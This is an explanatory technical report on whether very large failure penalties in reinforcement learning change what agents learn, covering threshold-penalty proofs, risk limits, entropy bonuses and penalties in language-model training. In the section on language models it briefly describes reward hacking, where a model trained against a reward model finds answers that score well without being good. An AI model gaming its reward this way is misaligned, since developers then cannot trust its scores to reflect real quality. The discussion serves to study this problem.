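# Do heavy penalties on rare failures distort what a trained agent learns?

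## What a failure penalty is and what is claimed for it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them. A failure penalty is a negative reward of size C that the agent receives when it enters a state or produces an output that the designer has defined as a failure, such as a robot falling over, a car hitting something, or a language model giving a wrong answer. Designers often make C very large because they think no other reward should make up for a crash. For a broad class of problems, there are proofs that this does no harm, in the sense that the best possible behavior is the same for every C above some threshold. These proofs don't establish whether the behavior that training actually produces also stays the same.

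### The basic terms

CartPole is a standard exercise in which an agent slides a cart to keep a pole balanced upright on it. Lambert (2025) uses it to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The *state* is a description of the world at one moment, here the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. An *action* is a push to the left or right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track. The *episode* (one attempt) ends as soon as either condition fails. This version has no failure penalty. When the pole falls, the agent loses only the rewards it would have gone on to earn, though that loss already discourages falls. Adding a reward of −100 on the step where the pole falls would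 introduce a failure penalty with C = 100.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's introduction to the subject, justifies discounting on the grounds that cash now is better than cash later and that an infinite sum of rewards may not converge without it. Discounting also shrinks later penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 incurred a hundred steps from now lowers the present return by only about 37. The *optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected return under the stated rewards, whether or not training finds it.

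A *value function* gives the expected return from a given state, or from a given state and action, if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. The dependence on the policy matters for penalties. A ledge above a drop has a high value under a policy that rarely falls and a very low value under one that often does. Nobody knows these values in advance, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate them. Other algorithms have no separate policy network. DQN (short for deep Q-network) trains one network to estimate the value of each action and then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

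The agent learns from what it tries, so it must sometimes *explore*, which means trying actions that currently look worse than its usual choice. *Exploration collapse* happens when an agent stops trying the actions it would need in order to learn the task. Its estimates for those actions may be badly wrong, and it gathers no new experience that could correct them.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays some episodes, and for each action it took the algorithm computes an *advantage*, written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the average value of that state under the current policy, so the advantage measures how much better the action was than what the agent usually does there. The algorithm then shifts the weights along

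Σ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over episodes. The second factor is the change in the weights that makes the action more probable. The sign of the advantage decides whether the action becomes more or less likely, and its magnitude decides how big the shift is. So C does two jobs. It helps to define the goal, and it also sets the size of individual steps in the learning. In practice algorithms soften the second effect. Subtracting a baseline such as V leaves the average update unchanged and makes it less noisy, as Lambert explains. PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most widely used methods, also stops pushing on an action once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction.

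### The claim, in its simplest form

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two routes. The safe route gives a reward of 8. The shortcut gives 10 but always ends in failure. Without a penalty, the agent should take the shortcut. With a failure penalty of C, the shortcut is worth 10 − C, so the safe route is better whenever C is above 2. At C = 3 the shortcut is worth 7, and at C = 3,000,000 it is worth −2,999,990. The agent should take the safe route in both cases, and its return is 8 in both because it never incurs the penalty.

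The *threshold penalty* is the smallest penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure can be avoided. In this problem it is 2. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain assumptions, a finite threshold exists for control problems in general, and they conclude that "larger penalties do not harm optimality."

This result is reassuring for anyone writing a reward function, since the threshold is rarely computable in a realistic problem. If overshooting it does no harm, the designer can skip the analysis and pick an enormous penalty. The usual alternative is a constraint, where the designer sets a limit on expected failures. Unlike a penalty, a constraint requires a special algorithm to maximize reward within that limit.

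### The optimal policy and the learned policy

The *learned policy* is the one that a particular algorithm produces with a particular network and amount of experience. It can differ from the optimal policy for many reasons unrelated to penalties. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on the deep-learning branch of the field, lists among the practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence results for tables of values carry over to neural networks. The arithmetic above shows that raising C from 3 to 3,000,000 does not change the optimal policy in the two-route problem. It does not show whether the learned policy changes, because it leaves out the learning process.

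Even in the two-route problem, two penalties that define exactly the same optimum produce very different training. If the policy has a single adjustable weight and starts at even odds between the routes, the average policy-gradient step toward the safe route is (C − 2)/4, before multiplying by the learning rate. That is 0.25 for C = 3 and about 750,000 for C = 3,000,000. Both steps are in the right direction, and in a problem this small the larger one does no damage, since it moves the policy to the safe route at once.

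Massiani and colleagues give the same caveat about their own theorem. They note that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or an ill-conditioned problem (one in which small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the answer) when people solve such problems numerically, using policies and value functions with adjustable parameters. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory any larger one would do. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) start from that practical concern and look for the smallest penalty whose optimal policies are as safe as the environment allows. They argue that a smaller penalty gives unsafe agents and a larger one makes training take longer.

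In this report, *distortion* means that raising the penalty beyond what the optimum requires causes the agent to learn a worse or different policy. This excludes several things that people also blame on penalties. If C is below the threshold and the agent crashes, the penalty was too small, and the agent may have learned its task perfectly. If a designer raises C from 1 to 3 in the two-route problem and the agent switches routes, the penalty is working as intended. Slower learning under a larger penalty counts as distortion only if the training budget runs out before the agent reaches the same policy. Poor learning under a single large penalty is at most a reason to suspect distortion. A strict test compares at least two penalties above the threshold, with the algorithm, the network and the amount of training held fixed.

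### Why a rare failure may be common at the start

An untrained robot falls constantly, so a penalty for falling applies often early in training. People who defend a huge penalty often picture a trained robot, which falls so rarely that the size of the penalty seems to matter little.

A variation on the two routes illustrates the difference. The shortcut is gone, and the safe route is now a narrow path that still gives a reward of 8 at the far end. The agent can also stay where it is, for a return of 0. The world is deterministic and a careful walker never falls, so the optimal policy is to walk the path, whatever the value of C. But an untrained agent still picks many of its steps at random. If it falls on half its attempts, and a fall brings no reward and a penalty of C, its expected return per attempt is ½ × 8 − ½ × C, or 4 − C/2. With C = 3, that is 2.5, which is better than staying put,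 so the agent has reason to keep practicing. Above C = 8, the expected return is negative, and with C = 3,000,000 it is about −1.5 million. The agent's best choice at its present skill is then to stay where it is.

Practice also makes the agent less likely to fall, so under a moderate penalty the outcome depends on whether it learns to walk before it learns to stay home. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, so a theorem about that policy can't be used to predict which the agent will learn first.

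Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, observed something close to this in a small grid world called Island Navigation. The agent had to reach a goal cell without stepping into water. Entering water gave a negative reward and ended the episode, and only reaching the goal gave a positive reward. Each episode used one of four maps, chosen at random, with different starts, goals and water cells, so that the agent could not just memorize a path. A DQN agent that saw only an image of the grid learned to assign low values to nearly every action everywhere. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until it reached the 100-step limit. It avoided the water but did not consistently reach the goal. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water, learned to tell risky cells from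 harmless ones and converged on an optimal policy.

Mani and colleagues attribute the failure to "primacy bias," the lasting influence of early experience on a network. This explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic of the narrow path. But the experiment compared agents with and without extra information and did not vary the size of the penalty. It therefore shows that early penalties can occur alongside a timid policy, but not how much the size of the penalty contributed.

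A large penalty C may stop the agent from learning in the first hour of training, and late in training it may make the agent's updates noisy. Once the agent falls on only one attempt in ten thousand, most batches of experience contain no falls, and the occasional batch with a fall includes a huge negative reward.

### Penalties in the training of language models

Lambert contrasts the usual agent, which starts with a random policy, with a language model, which already has strong abilities from pretraining on text. How often the language model fails at first depends on the prompt, and it may get one question right every time but never get another right.

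Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. Next they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to give answers scores that predict those judgments. Finally the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely. In CartPole terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, so an episode usually lasts one step and discounting has no effect. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. In either setting, a failure penalty is a negative score for a kind of output the developers want to prevent. When they penalize wrong answers, they may also let the model decline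 to answer, usually for a score of zero. Researchers call this *abstention*.

The *KL penalty* is a different kind of penalty, meant to limit reward hacking. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being good. To limit this, developers maximize the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The divergence measures how far the two models' output probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. In the version that subtracts the penalty from the reward, an answer that has become a hundred times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 4.6β (the natural logarithm of 100, times β). The KL penalty applies to good and bad answers alike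 and grows gradually, whereas a failure penalty subtracts a fixed amount for one class of outputs. The KL penalty is no longer universal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent models whose developers left it out, and Lambert reports that many training setups for reasoning models omit it entirely.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers (64 in DeepSeek's own run), and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The advantage of that answer is

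Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token, or word fragment, in the answer gets this same advantage. Take a group of four in which a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With two correct answers the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. With one correct answer it gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes next to nothing, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. The division by the standard deviation also keeps a larger penalty from passing straight through into a larger update. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

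### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs establish which policy is optimal under stated assumptions, but not how an algorithm reaches it. Where those assumptions fail, a larger penalty may change even the optimal policy. Calculations of how many samples an estimate needs, or how noisy an update becomes, describe an idealized part of learning. A test on an isolated network can identify a mechanism, such as very large training targets disrupting the network's weights, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism affects the outcome of a full training run that clips and rescales its updates.

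Penalty sweeps come closest to testing distortion as defined, because researchers retrain the same agent and vary only C, but the tasks tend to be simulated and fairly simple. Reports from robot and driving projects are more realistic, but the engineers change several things at once and have little reason to report a penalty that caused no trouble. Language-model experiments start from a pretrained model, use short episodes and often use a group-relative advantage, so applying their findings to robots, or robot findings to language models, needs further argument.

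## Proofs that a large enough penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

A car that is speeding toward a wall and is too close to stop hasn't crashed yet, but it will. A penalty on crashing therefore has to keep the agent out of every state where a crash is unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues handle this with an idea from control theory, the *viability kernel*, which is the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid failure forever. The car is in the kernel as long as it can still brake in time.

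From any state outside the kernel, every policy eventually fails. The theorem makes the slightly stronger assumption that they all fail within a fixed number of steps, T_f. This always holds in a deterministic world with finitely many states and actions, because an agent that lasted long enough would have to revisit a state and could then repeat the same loop forever without failing. It often doesn't hold in smooth models of physical systems, where a robot that starts just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fall. Massiani and colleagues think the models are wrong on this point. They give the example of landing honeybees, which in theory slow down so gradually that they never touch down, but in practice stick their legs out and land.

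### Why the penalty does not reach the safe states

The theorem also assumes bounded rewards and deterministic dynamics. Under these assumptions, an agent that fails after T steps receives its ordinary return minus γ^T · C, and an agent that never fails receives just its ordinary return.

From any state inside the kernel, at least one policy never fails. The best return from that state is therefore at least V, the highest return of any safe policy, and V does not depend on C because safe policies never incur the penalty. From any state outside the kernel, every policy fails within T_f steps. Every return there includes a penalty of at least γ^(T_f) · C, so the best return falls without limit as C grows.

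At some finite C, then, the best state outside the kernel is worth less than the worst state inside it, by enough to outweigh any reward the agent could collect while leaving. At that penalty or any larger one, no optimal policy leaves the kernel. To see why, suppose a policy starts inside the kernel and eventually fails. A second policy can copy it up to its last step inside and then switch to safe behavior. Both collect the same rewards until they diverge, and the second does better after that, so the failing policy was not optimal.

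That means only safe policies can be optimal, and none of them ever incurs the penalty C. The best safe policy and its return are therefore the same for every C above the threshold. Raising C further lowers only the values of states that an optimal agent never visits once it is inside the kernel. The same argument, applied to a single decision, explains why the return in the two-route problem was 8 at both C = 3 and C = 3,000,000.

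### How large the penalty has to be

For problems that proceed in discrete steps, Massiani and colleagues give a penalty that is always sufficient:

C* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T_f + 1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f).

The terms in the square brackets measure how much an agent could gain by leaving the kernel. The first term is the most it can earn once a crash is unavoidable. R_out is the highest reward available outside the kernel, and the fraction next to it adds up that reward, with discounting, over the time before the crash. The second term compares r_out, the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, with r_in, the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the value of the worst state inside the kernel under the best safe policy. If safe behavior earns a high reward from every state in the kernel, V_min is high and the required penalty is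 small.

The division by γ^(T_f) usually matters most. The agent decides to leave the kernel now but receives the penalty up to T_f steps later, after discounting has shrunk it. The penalty therefore has to grow exponentially with the delay to have the same effect on the decision. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe state is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. The formula then gives about 23 if failure follows within 10 steps and about 2,150 if it can take 50.

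An agent that can delay an unavoidable crash needs a heavier penalty than one that crashes at once, because the delay gives it time to collect rewards and postpones the penalty. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. For example, the designer could penalize a walking robot when its torso tips past the point of recovery, without waiting for it to hit the floor.

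The formula generally overstates the smallest sufficient penalty, because it combines the worst case for every term. It is exact in one example, in which a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing any. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while falling and then breaks. The safe drive from the near edge to the far end takes 5 units of time. For an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of e per unit of time, the threshold penalty is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and about 295 if it lasts five.

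A more farsighted agent does not always need a smaller penalty. With the fall kept at one unit, making the agent five times as shortsighted raises the threshold from 4.4 to about 59. Making the agent ten times as farsighted also raises the threshold, though only to about 5.4, because it then counts the whole loss from driving to the far end. With no discounting, the drive would reduce total reward by 5 and the fall would add 1, so the penalty would have to exceed 6.

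Their other example is a simplified satellite. It fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range, and its thruster can push it toward the planet or away from it. The task is to settle at a distance of 10. Massiani and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into a grid of 401 by 301 states and computed the value functions by brute force, with γ = 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 for being at rest at the right distance and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. They then tried two rewards of the sort that engineers write to give an agent more guidance:

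- A reward of 1 for being within one unit of the right distance, at any speed, raised the threshold to 111. A satellite on its way to a crash could collect the reward as it flew through the zone.
- A charge of 1 for moving fast, plus a small charge for using the thruster, raised the threshold to 136. Some safe states then required so much costly maneuvering that crashing was the better deal under a smaller penalty.

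So with rewards of about 1, a penalty of 100 would have been too small in both cases, partly because the discount factor is low. At γ = 0.6, a penalty of 111 that is nine steps away counts for only about 1.1 in the present decision. A penalty that looks far too large next to the rewards may still be below the threshold, which is the best argument for setting it high.

### A bound for penalties charged at every step

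Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a simpler bound with a similar argument. In their setup, an agent that fails stays in the failed state and loses C at every step from then on. Let H be the largest possible number of steps between the action that makes failure inevitable and the failure itself, and let every ordinary reward lie between r_min and r_max.

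After a fatal action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then lose C forever. With discounting, that adds up to

[ r_max · (1 − γ^H) − C · γ^H ] / (1 − γ).

An agent that takes a safe action can at worst collect r_min forever, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

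C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.11 a step with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the values that Thomas and colleagues used in their experiments. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, it is about 193 a step. The agent receives the penalty at every step from the failure onward, so the equivalent one-off penalty is C / (1 − γ), or about 10.6 in the first case and 1,930 in the second.

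The original derivation has a small error. Thomas and colleagues count H from the first doomed state, which comes one step after the fatal action, so the exponent should be H + 1. This correction changes little in the first case and raises 193 to about 215 in the second. The equivalent one-off penalty is then about 2,146, within a single reward of the result of Massiani and colleagues' formula for the same numbers.

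Both bounds assume that the optimal policy is available, which in practice means knowing how the world responds to each action. Thomas and colleagues partly relax this assumption with an agent that learns to predict a set of possible next states and plans as if the worst of them will happen. If the set always includes the true next state, the values the agent computes are never higher than the true ones. When the penalty satisfies the bound, every fatal action is worth less than r_min / (1 − γ), so any action whose computed value reaches this threshold must be safe. The guarantee covers only states where such an action exists, and far from the agent's past experience the set of predictions may have to be so wide that no action reaches the threshold. The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues ran averages over several models instead of assuming the worst. They found that this worked better,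 probably because planning for the worst was too conservative and hurt exploration.

### The Minmax penalty

A designer who reuses an environment for many tasks might want one penalty that works for all of them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. They relate it to two properties of the environment. The *diameter*, D, is the longest average time to end an episode among policies that are certain to end it. The *controllability*, K, is the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' probabilities of ending up in an unsafe state.

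In their original 2023 paper the penalty was

(r_max − r_min) · D / K.

A reckless policy can earn at most r_max · D in reward before the episode ends, and a careful one earns at least r_min · D, so recklessness gains at most (r_max − r_min) · D. It also raises the probability of failure by at least K, which raises the expected penalty by at least K · C. The careful policy is therefore better whenever C exceeds (r_max − r_min) · D / K. In an environment with rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter of 100 and full control over whether the agent fails (K = 1), this threshold is 100. If the agent's actions often misfire, so that the most careful policy is only one percentage point safer than the next best (K = 0.01), the threshold is 10,000, because the penalty must be larger when care prevents fewer failures.

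This argument treats r_min · D as the lowest possible return for an episode, which is correct only if the lowest reward is zero or negative. If every reward is positive, a long episode that ends in failure may have a higher return than a short safe one, and the formula can give too small a penalty.

The 2023 theorem also states, incorrectly, that under any smaller penalty the optimal policy is unsafe for all reward functions. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three routes. Two are safe and give rewards of 10 and 0, and the third leads straight to failure and gives only the penalty. The rewards span 10, the diameter is 1 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 10. But with a penalty of 1, the routes are worth 10, 0 and −1, so the optimal policy takes the safe route worth 10. It would do so even with no penalty. The satellite with the simple reward is also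 a counterexample, this time in a control problem, since any positive penalty was enough there.

The definition implies only that, for any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty, at least one set of task rewards has an optimal policy that is less safe than it could be. A designer with a particular task in mind may need a much smaller penalty.

Later versions of the work make weaker claims. A 2024 revision by Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound and proves that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. The abstract no longer mentions an exact bound. The penalty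 rule may well be sensible, but it relies on estimates that can be badly wrong early in training.

### The same idea in constrained optimization

Mathematicians had results of this kind long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning. Suppose we want to maximize 10x − x² while keeping x at or below 3. Without the limit, the best choice is x = 5. At x = 3, the value is still rising at a rate of 4 per unit of x. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best achievable value grows as the limit is relaxed. Now suppose we remove the limit and instead subtract κ for each unit by which x exceeds 3. If κ is above 4, the penalty for exceeding 3 outweighs the gain, so the best choice is exactly x = 3, whether κ is 5 or 5 million. Optimization researchers call a penalty *exact* when a finite penalty gives the same solution as the constrained problem.

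*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a short proof for convex problems, meaning those in which the objective curves downward and the set of allowed points has no dents. If λ is the multiplier, breaking the limit by an amount d can raise the objective by at most λd. The penalty is κd, so the net gain is at most (λ − κ) · d, which is negative whenever κ is greater than λ.

Whether a finite coefficient is enough depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty in the example is κ(x − 3)² instead, the best choice is x = 3 + 2/(1 + κ), which is 3.4 for κ = 4 and 3.02 for κ = 99, but never exactly 3. A squared penalty is so small near the limit that a slight violation always gains more than it loses. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly, and that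 only certain penalties with a kink at the limit can do so with a finite one. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, warns that the kink may complicate the search for the optimum, while squared penalties suffer from ill-conditioning.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) restates the earlier theorem by describing the discounted risk of failure as an exact penalty function, though it stops being one if the agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly. The penalty is C times the risk, so it rises linearly as soon as there is any risk, like the penalty of κ per unit above 3.

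The theorem about convex problems does not cover this case by itself, because it requires at least one point strictly inside the limit. Risk can't be negative, so when the limit on risk is zero, no policy can be strictly inside it. Massiani and colleagues therefore needed a separate argument, and their assumption about the time to failure makes the threshold finite.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the exact-penalty theorem to the problem that an algorithm solves at each policy update. It states that the constrained and penalized problems have the same solutions when the penalty factor is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The factor should be strictly larger, because at equality the penalty for a violation can exactly cancel the gain from it. More seriously, the proof starts from a point that satisfies the standard first-order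 conditions for a constrained optimum. Those conditions guarantee a global optimum in a convex problem, but the training objective of a neural network isn't convex.

*The Weakest Link* (2026) extends the argument to language models trained to reason under a cap on a cost measured along each answer. As the penalty for breaking the cap goes to infinity, the expected return of any policy with a positive probability of breaking it goes to minus infinity. So if the optimal policy has a finite return in the limit, it never breaks the cap. This requires that some policy can stay within the cap. To ensure that one can, the paper proposes setting the cap near the top of the range of costs found in correct answers from a model trained by imitation. A policy that produced only the answers below the cap would then qualify. But a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so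 it can approach such a policy but not match it.

### The limits that Massiani and colleagues acknowledge

Massiani and colleagues warn about poor exploration and ill-conditioning, and note that optimization researchers have long known about the second problem. *Augmented Lagrangian* methods address it by adjusting the penalty during optimization, keeping it small but large enough to bring the solution close to the constrained one.

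Their main reservation is about neural networks. The proof depends on lowering the values of states outside the kernel without changing the values of those inside it. A table allows this because each state has its own entry. A network computes all its values from the same weights, so an update that lowers the value of a state outside the kernel usually also changes the values of nearby states inside it. Massiani and colleagues accept that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they call it "an important open question" whether a finite penalty still guarantees policies that are both safe and optimal.

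The proof uses the values of an agent that acts optimally from each state onward. During training, a critic estimates the values of the current policy, which still fails some of the time, so the penalty lowers the critic's estimates inside the kernel too, even when they are stored in a table.

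## Conditions under which a larger penalty does change the best policy

The proofs rely on the best policy never incurring the penalty. If even the best policy sometimes fails, its return depends on C, and raising C can make a different policy the best one. The best policy may fail because the world is random, the designer tolerates some failures, the reward includes a bonus for random behavior, or the agent has to keep exploring. When the best policy changes, even an agent that learned perfectly would behave differently.

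### Risks that care cannot remove

Suppose a delivery robot has three options. A fast route earns a reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.001. A slow route earns 8 and fails with probability 0.0005. Staying put earns 0 and never fails. If each failure carries a penalty C and a failed trip still earns its reward, the average return is 10 − 0.001C for the fast route and 8 − 0.0005C for the slow route.

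| Penalty C | Fast route | Slow route | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 20,000 | −10 | −2 | 0 |

The fast route is best when the penalty C is below 4,000. Between 4,000 and 16,000, the slow route is best because halving the risk outweighs the 2 units of lost reward. Above 16,000, the robot should stay where it is.

The conclusion of the theorem still holds here. Above the threshold penalty of 16,000, the best policy never fails and has a return of 0, whether C is 20,000 or 20 million. But that policy is inaction, so a designer who chose an enormous penalty because the theorem implies it is harmless would get a robot that never leaves the depot.

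That would be a mistake unless a failure really is that bad. Suppose the true cost of a failure is 10,000. The slow route is then worth 3 a trip, and the other two options are worth nothing. If the designer sets C to 100,000 to be safe, the robot stays put and the designer loses 3 on every trip it could have made. *CSPO* lists overly conservative behavior among the drawbacks of large penalties in random environments. Training problems can cause such behavior, but here even a perfect optimizer would stay put. A motionless robot is therefore not proof of a learning failure. This case differs from one where an agent stands still even though a safe and productive policy exists.

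If staying put has a risk of 0.0001, because another vehicle might hit the parked robot, the slow route is best up to C = 20,000. Above that, the robot should again stay put, but now only because staying put is the option least likely to fail. If the risk of staying put were 0.0007, the slow route would be best at every penalty above 4,000. Once C is large enough, the best option is always the one with the lowest probability of failure, and the payments matter only when options are tied for the lowest. The best available return also keeps falling as C grows, instead of levelling off. When staying put has a risk of 0.0001, that return is −2 at C = 20,000 and −100 at C = 1,000,000.

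Massiani and colleagues expect their deterministic theorem to carry over to a world with random disturbances if the viability kernel is replaced with the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which a policy can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to harm optimality, and they suggest a limit on risk instead.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, prove a general version of the parked-robot result. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in a world with chance.) They study agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest cost but may get stuck in a dead end, from which they can't reach it. In one of their examples, a traveler who misses a concert because of a tight flight connection loses only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight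 may be worth the risk. In the other, the penalty for a fatal accident on Everest is in effect infinite, so climbers should first maximize their chance of success and then minimize cost. The paper shows that these two approaches agree once the dead-end penalty is above some finite threshold, so that every optimal policy has the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal.

Their theorem states that the optimal policies are exactly the same under both approaches, which is slightly too strong when two policies are equally likely to succeed. The climbers' rule then compares only the costs of successful trips, while the penalized problem also counts the costs of failed trips, so the two can rank these policies differently whatever the size of the penalty. The result about the probability of success is unaffected.

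In this setup, an agent that gives up incurs the full penalty, so it can't avoid the penalty by doing nothing. If the delivery robot also incurred C for staying put, the slow route would be best at every penalty above 4,000. So a designer can rule out inaction by defining failure as not completing the task. The penalty then favors the most reliable way of completing it. Kolobov and colleagues tried a penalty of 500 on 21 planning problems, most with unavoidable dead ends, and it was high enough to maximize the probability of success in all of them. Their algorithms were given a full description of each problem, so these results concern the best policy, not what an agent would learn from experience.

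The threshold can be high when the options have similar risks. In the robot example, it is the difference in reward divided by the difference in failure probability, for the same reason that the Minmax penalty divides by the controllability. Thomas and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they outline how their bound might extend to random worlds. They call an action safe if the agent can afterward keep its probability of failure below p, and they assume that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. A large enough penalty then makes every safe action better than every unsafe one, but only if q · γ^H is greater than p. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 0.5, the required penalty is about 1.2 a step for p = 0.01 and 10.5 for p = 0.4. Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can never exceed p, but the condition would then be impossible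 to meet. The argument works only in a world without actions of intermediate risk, where q can be well above p.

### A tolerated level of risk

Many designers would accept a small chance of failure and want the best policy within that limit. Massiani and colleagues show with a two-state example that a fixed penalty may be unable to produce that policy.

The agent starts in a safe state. It can stay there for no reward, or take a risky action that gives a reward of 1 immediately but always causes failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so a failure penalty of C counts as 0.1C when the agent chooses. The designer limits the discounted risk, which is the probability of failure times the discount factor, to 0.01. The best policy within that limit therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

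If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected return under a penalty is

θ · (1 − 0.1C).

Below C = 10 this is highest at θ = 1, so the agent should always take the risky action, at ten times the permitted risk. Above C = 10 it should never take it. At exactly C = 10 the return is 0 for every θ. The policy that the designer wants is then optimal, but so is certain failure, and an algorithm that maximizes return has no reason to prefer one to the other. (This treats the decision as a single choice. If an agent that stays gets to choose again at every step, the right probability is 1/11 and the tie still occurs at C = 10.)

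If the designer raised the permitted risk from 0.01 to 0.05, the right probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The penalized problem would stay the same, because it does not include this limit.

The difficulty arises because a problem with a limit on risk often has a random optimal policy, which mixes a rewarding action with a safe one in the right proportion. A problem without constraints always has at least one optimal policy that isn't random, and mixing is optimal only between actions of equal value. A result called *strong duality* guarantees that at some penalty the desired policy is among the optimal ones, but the others may not be acceptable. A limit of zero avoids this problem because it forbids every action that leaves the viability kernel. This reduces the task to an ordinary problem inside the kernel, which is why the theorem works there.

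Even if random policies are ruled out, there may be no penalty that makes the action the designer wants optimal. *Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning under a limit on the probability of failure, gives an example with three actions. The designer wants the best action that the limit allows, but a second action is optimal for any penalty below 125 and a third for any penalty above it. At 125 the second and third actions tie, and both are still better than the one the designer wants.

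In the delivery robot example, suppose staying put is again free of risk and the slow route's reward is cut from 8 to 4. If the designer accepts a failure probability of up to 0.0005 and does not want the robot to choose at random, the slow route is the right choice. But the fast route is now best up to a penalty of C = 10,000, and staying put is best above it. At C = 10,000, both are worth 0 and the slow route is worth −1. An even mixture of the fast route and staying put has the same risk as the slow route and an average reward of 5, so the slow route is not the best policy at any penalty. *Vulcan* describes an earlier method that solves the penalized problem repeatedly and keeps lowering the penalty as long as the resulting policy respects the limit. In this example, that method would end with the robot staying put.

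### Bonuses for random behavior

Some algorithms reward the agent for being unpredictable, mainly so that it explores. The usual measure of unpredictability is *entropy*, which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it chooses among four actions with equal probability. At each step the agent receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy, where α is the *temperature*. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for simulated robots, works this way.

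With such a bonus, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the value of the action, including future bonuses. This number is never zero, so even a fatal action keeps some probability. Suppose the agent makes one choice between a safe action worth 0 and a fatal one worth −C. The probability of the fatal action is

1 / (1 + e^(C/α)).

At a temperature of 1, this probability is about 0.7% for C = 5 and 0.005% for C = 10. It shrinks as C grows but never reaches zero. At a temperature of 10, it is still 27% for C = 10.

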